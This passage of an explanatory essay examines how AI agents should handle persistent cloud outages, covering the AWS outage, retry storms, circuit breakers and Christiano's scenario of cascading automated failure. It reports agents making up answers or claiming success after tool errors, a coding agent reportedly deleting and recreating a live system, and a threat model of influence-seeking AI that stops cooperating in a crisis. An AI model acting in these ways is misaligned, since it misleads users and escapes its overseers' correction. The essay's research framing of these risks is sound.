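The second failure continued after the database recovered. EC2, the service that rents virtual machines, needs a current lease on a physical server before it can start a new machine there. Many leases expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, there were so many leases to renew that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it, and eventually limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

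No published record appears to exist of how AI agents behaved during the outage. AWS's summary doesn't mention them. Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025) lists the companies behind ChatGPT and Perplexity among those that reported disruptions, but that tells us nothing about what an agent did halfway through a task. (A smaller AWS outage in December 2025 did involve an agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a report that Amazon's Kiro tool caused it, which Amazon disputes, blaming access controls.)

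The October event can still show which conditions an agent would have to handle.

| During the outage | In most training environments |
| --- | --- |
| DynamoDB was unreachable for almost three hours | A retry or another route gets past the fault |
| One missing record disrupted dozens of services | Faults hit tools separately |
| Some users couldn't log in because of the database fault | Most errors come from the agent's own mistakes |
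| The service that issues temporary credentials recovered at 1:19 am and had errors again from 8:31 | The fault rate stays constant during a rollout |
| Copies of some databases in other regions worked, but updates between regions were delayed | A spare tool gives the same answer as the broken one |

There are partial exceptions. *Bench2Robust* blocks every route in some episodes but doesn't reward stopping. STT-Arena's training rewards an agent for reporting that a task has become impossible.

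Misleading errors may be the hardest of these conditions to reproduce. AWS's support site switched to another region as designed, and it could bypass the account system if that system returned no answer. But the system returned invalid answers, so the site locked out legitimate users. EC2 reported "insufficient capacity" when the servers existed but had no leases. An agent that took this message literally might wrongly tell its user that Amazon had run out of servers.

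Test environments often make the cause easier to infer. Kaynar and colleagues made every timeout and network error in RetryRealistic temporary, so neither error comes from a persistent outage. *When Tools Fail* (2026) includes temporary and permanent versions of both visible and silent faults, so an agent can't tell how long a fault will last by whether it produces an error.

### How many failures suggest an outage

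Bayes' rule gave a 91% chance of an outage after three errors at the airline, where the search was down for one task in a hundred. Suppose instead that a service is down for one task in a thousand (0.1%), and each call otherwise still fails independently 10% of the time. After n failures in a row,

P(outage | n failures) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1ⁿ).

The odds of an outage start at 1 to 999, and each failed call multiplies them by 10, so after three failures they are about even. Calls succeed 90% of the time when there is no outage and never during one, so the next call's chance of success is 0.9 × (1 − P), where P is the current probability of an outage.

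| Failures in a row | Chance of an outage | Chance that the next call works | The same chance if outages never occur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 89% | 90% |
| 2 | 9% | 82% | 90% |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 90% |
| 4 | 91% | 8% | 90% |

If a completed booking earns a reward of 1 and each call carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent should try again after three failures and stop after four. But in an environment where outages never occur, every call has a 90% chance of working, so the agent should keep retrying until one works.

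Such an environment would also produce four failures in a row in only one in 10,000 sequences of calls, so training would do little to shape what the agent does after them. Zhou and colleagues found that the ToolRL-DR model was more likely to call again, which could make matters worse in an outage.

Adding outages to the training environment would correct the probabilities, but the developer would still have to reward the agent for stopping when it should or penalize it for each call.

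Shared faults make the calculation harder. Suppose the airline's flight search, payment tool, email and customer database all run in the same cloud region, and each fails once. An agent that treats the four tools separately puts the chance of an outage at about 1% for each. If one outage would disable all four, the four failures are as strong evidence as four failures of a single tool, and the chance of an outage is 91%. The agent can infer this only if it knows what the tools depend on. Switching tools also helps less when they share a dependency. Two independent tools that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1% of the time, but if both depend on DynamoDB, both fail whenever DynamoDB does.

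### When many agents retry at once

Random faults affect different agents at different times, so their retries are spread out. If each call fails 10% of the time and every agent retries until it succeeds, the service receives an average of 1 / (1 − 0.1) calls per task, or about 11% more than normal. In an outage, every agent's calls fail at once, and only the delay between retries limits the load.

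Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish" because each client uses more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. Retries also multiply when software has several layers. If a request passes through five services and each tries three times, the database at the end can receive 3⁵, or 243, times its normal load. An agent adds another layer. If it makes a call four times and the software library beneath it tries each call three times, the service receives 12 requests.

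*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines a *metastable failure* as one whose effects continue after the original fault has gone. Retries are a common cause, and they sustained more than half of the 22 such failures in an earlier study cited by *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). The collapse of EC2's lease system fits the definition, but the repeated work came from inside AWS, and AWS's summary doesn't attribute the collapse to customers' retries. Many of those retries would never have reached DynamoDB anyway, because its address was missing. Outside programs would have posed a greater danger when the address returned and all those waiting could connect.

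Programs that call language models have already caused a small retry storm. In tests for *ContinuityBench* (2026), the main model provider failed and 100 requests moved to a backup provider, which could limit users to as few as 15 requests a minute. The clients retried each rejected request after two seconds. At that rate, 100 clients can send up to 3,000 requests a minute, 200 times the limit. The backup stayed unavailable until the developers changed how the clients retried.

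The solution was *exponential backoff with jitter*. Under exponential backoff, a client waits longer after each failure, for example 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds. Jitter adds a random amount to each wait so that clients that failed together don't all return together. With this change, a run of 750 requests finished without a dropped connection.

A *circuit breaker* goes further by stopping the calls. It counts recent failures, and when they pass a threshold, it rejects new calls without contacting the service. After a set time, it lets a few calls through and resumes normal traffic if they succeed. Amazon warns that circuit breakers are hard to test and can delay recovery. It prefers to limit retries with a *token bucket*, in which each retry uses a token and clients can retry only at a fixed rate once the tokens run out.

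Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, simulated these policies in a chain of five services, three of which were failing 60% of requests. Without retries, 55.4% of requests succeeded. With up to three retries per service, only 41.5% did, even with backoff and jitter, because the retries took queue space that new requests needed. A retry budget that shrank as failures increased brought the success rate back to 54.9%. A circuit breaker also kept the load close to normal. Because the queues rejected excess requests in all of these runs, ordinary retries raised the load by only 34%, far less than the tenfold increase the paper's formula predicted.

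No comparable measurement exists for a large population of agents. A language model may take several seconds to choose its next call, which would slow its retries. But an agent can send many calls at once or write a script that does.

### Whether the rules belong outside the model

Engineers have handled overloaded services with fixed rules for decades, so a developer might reasonably leave the whole problem to the software around the model. A circuit breaker can pool evidence from every agent that uses a service. If the first calls of four agents fail together and an outage would affect all four, the breaker has as much evidence as one agent gets from four failures. It can then stop the other agents before they retry.

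Fixed rules are also more consistent than a model's judgment. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested what models do after a timeout, when repeating a call might carry out an action twice. An *idempotency key* prevents this by marking repeated requests as the same action. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when another key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when that label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. Software can attach the valid key automatically, however the other key is labelled.

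Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, offer some evidence that the surrounding software matters more than model size when tools fail. They sorted failure reports from 1,774 open-source tool projects by type and duration, then produced faults in the same proportions. About 91% were permanent and fewer than 1% were transient, though this probably overstates permanent faults because people are more likely to report problems that persist. The faults cut the average task score by 60%. A 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its score than a 20-billion-parameter one, while results differed among the three agent frameworks. The frameworks also differed in how they plan, so the comparison doesn't isolate error handling.

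Rules based on error types can still be wrong. The agent framework in *EffGen* (2026) has a circuit breaker and never retries after an authentication failure. This is usually sensible, but in October some login failures were symptoms of the outage and disappeared when the database came back. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that checking whether an action took effect before repeating it reduced duplicate actions without changing the model, but the check fails if it reads outdated information.

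More importantly, these rules control calls but not what the agent does afterwards. When a circuit breaker opens, the agent gets an explicit error and still has to decide whether to report the outage, look for another route or undo half-finished work. In the sandbox that Lv and colleagues built, trained agents often made up an answer after such an error. Retry limits and circuit breakers are best left to software, which can apply them to every agent at once, but agents still have to be trained to respond to the error.

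### When automated systems fail together

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a much larger danger in *What failure looks like* (2019). He imagines a society so dependent on automated systems that it couldn't recover if many of them failed together. In his scenario, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few systems to malfunction. Their failures worsen the disturbance and push other systems further from their training conditions, so those fail too. Frightened people add to the breakdown. Christiano thinks avoiding this risk would require a large and perhaps expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines.

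Christiano connects this chain of failures to a separate claim that training might produce systems that seek influence, because behaving well would help them gain it. In a crisis from which people couldn't recover, such systems would no longer have a reason to cooperate. He considers influence-seeking "very plausible" but says he doesn't know how often training would produce it, and he calls any precise vision of catastrophe highly unlikely. Automated systems could fail together without seeking influence, but he sees the influence-seeking systems that remain afterwards as the key difference from an ordinary accident.

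A less dramatic possibility is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a well-known example of a video game agent that seemed to learn to collect a coin. When researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

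The risk is greatest when the two goals rarely require different actions in training but often do in deployment, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) sets out formally. Training only on solvable tasks could create this situation. If every flight can be booked, "complete the booking" and "do what the customer would want" require nearly the same actions. During an outage the actions differ, because the customer would want an honest report.

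An agent that invents an answer during an outage may have the wrong goal, but it may also have missed the fault or never learned how to stop. Tests that score only the final answer can't separate these explanations. A better test would first check that the agent recognises the outage and can report it when asked, then see whether it still claims success to finish the task.

The evidence on tool faults supports the first step in Christiano's chain. Individual agents mishandle persistent faults, and in Lv and colleagues' experiment, supervised training on clean examples almost eliminated refusals. It is less certain that many agents would make the same mistakes at the same time. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that in financial markets, the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weaker models from the same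 company. Using several providers may offer less protection than it seems, although it is unclear from the paper whether the pattern holds elsewhere. The October outage shows that systems with nothing else in common can fail simultaneously when they depend on the same cloud.

The later steps remain conjecture. Tests of tool faults usually put one agent in a private sandbox, where its mistakes can't disrupt services that other agents need. They also don't measure whether an agent seeks influence. In a test closer to a real outage, many agents would share a service with limited capacity. Researchers would shut the service down partway through the agents' tasks, then measure what the agents report and how quickly the service recovers.

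Recovery would be harder if the people or systems doing the repairs depended on the failed service. In October, AWS's engineers had to restore some of their internal tools before they could continue the repair. If agents had been doing that work through the same tools, the outage would have stopped them too.
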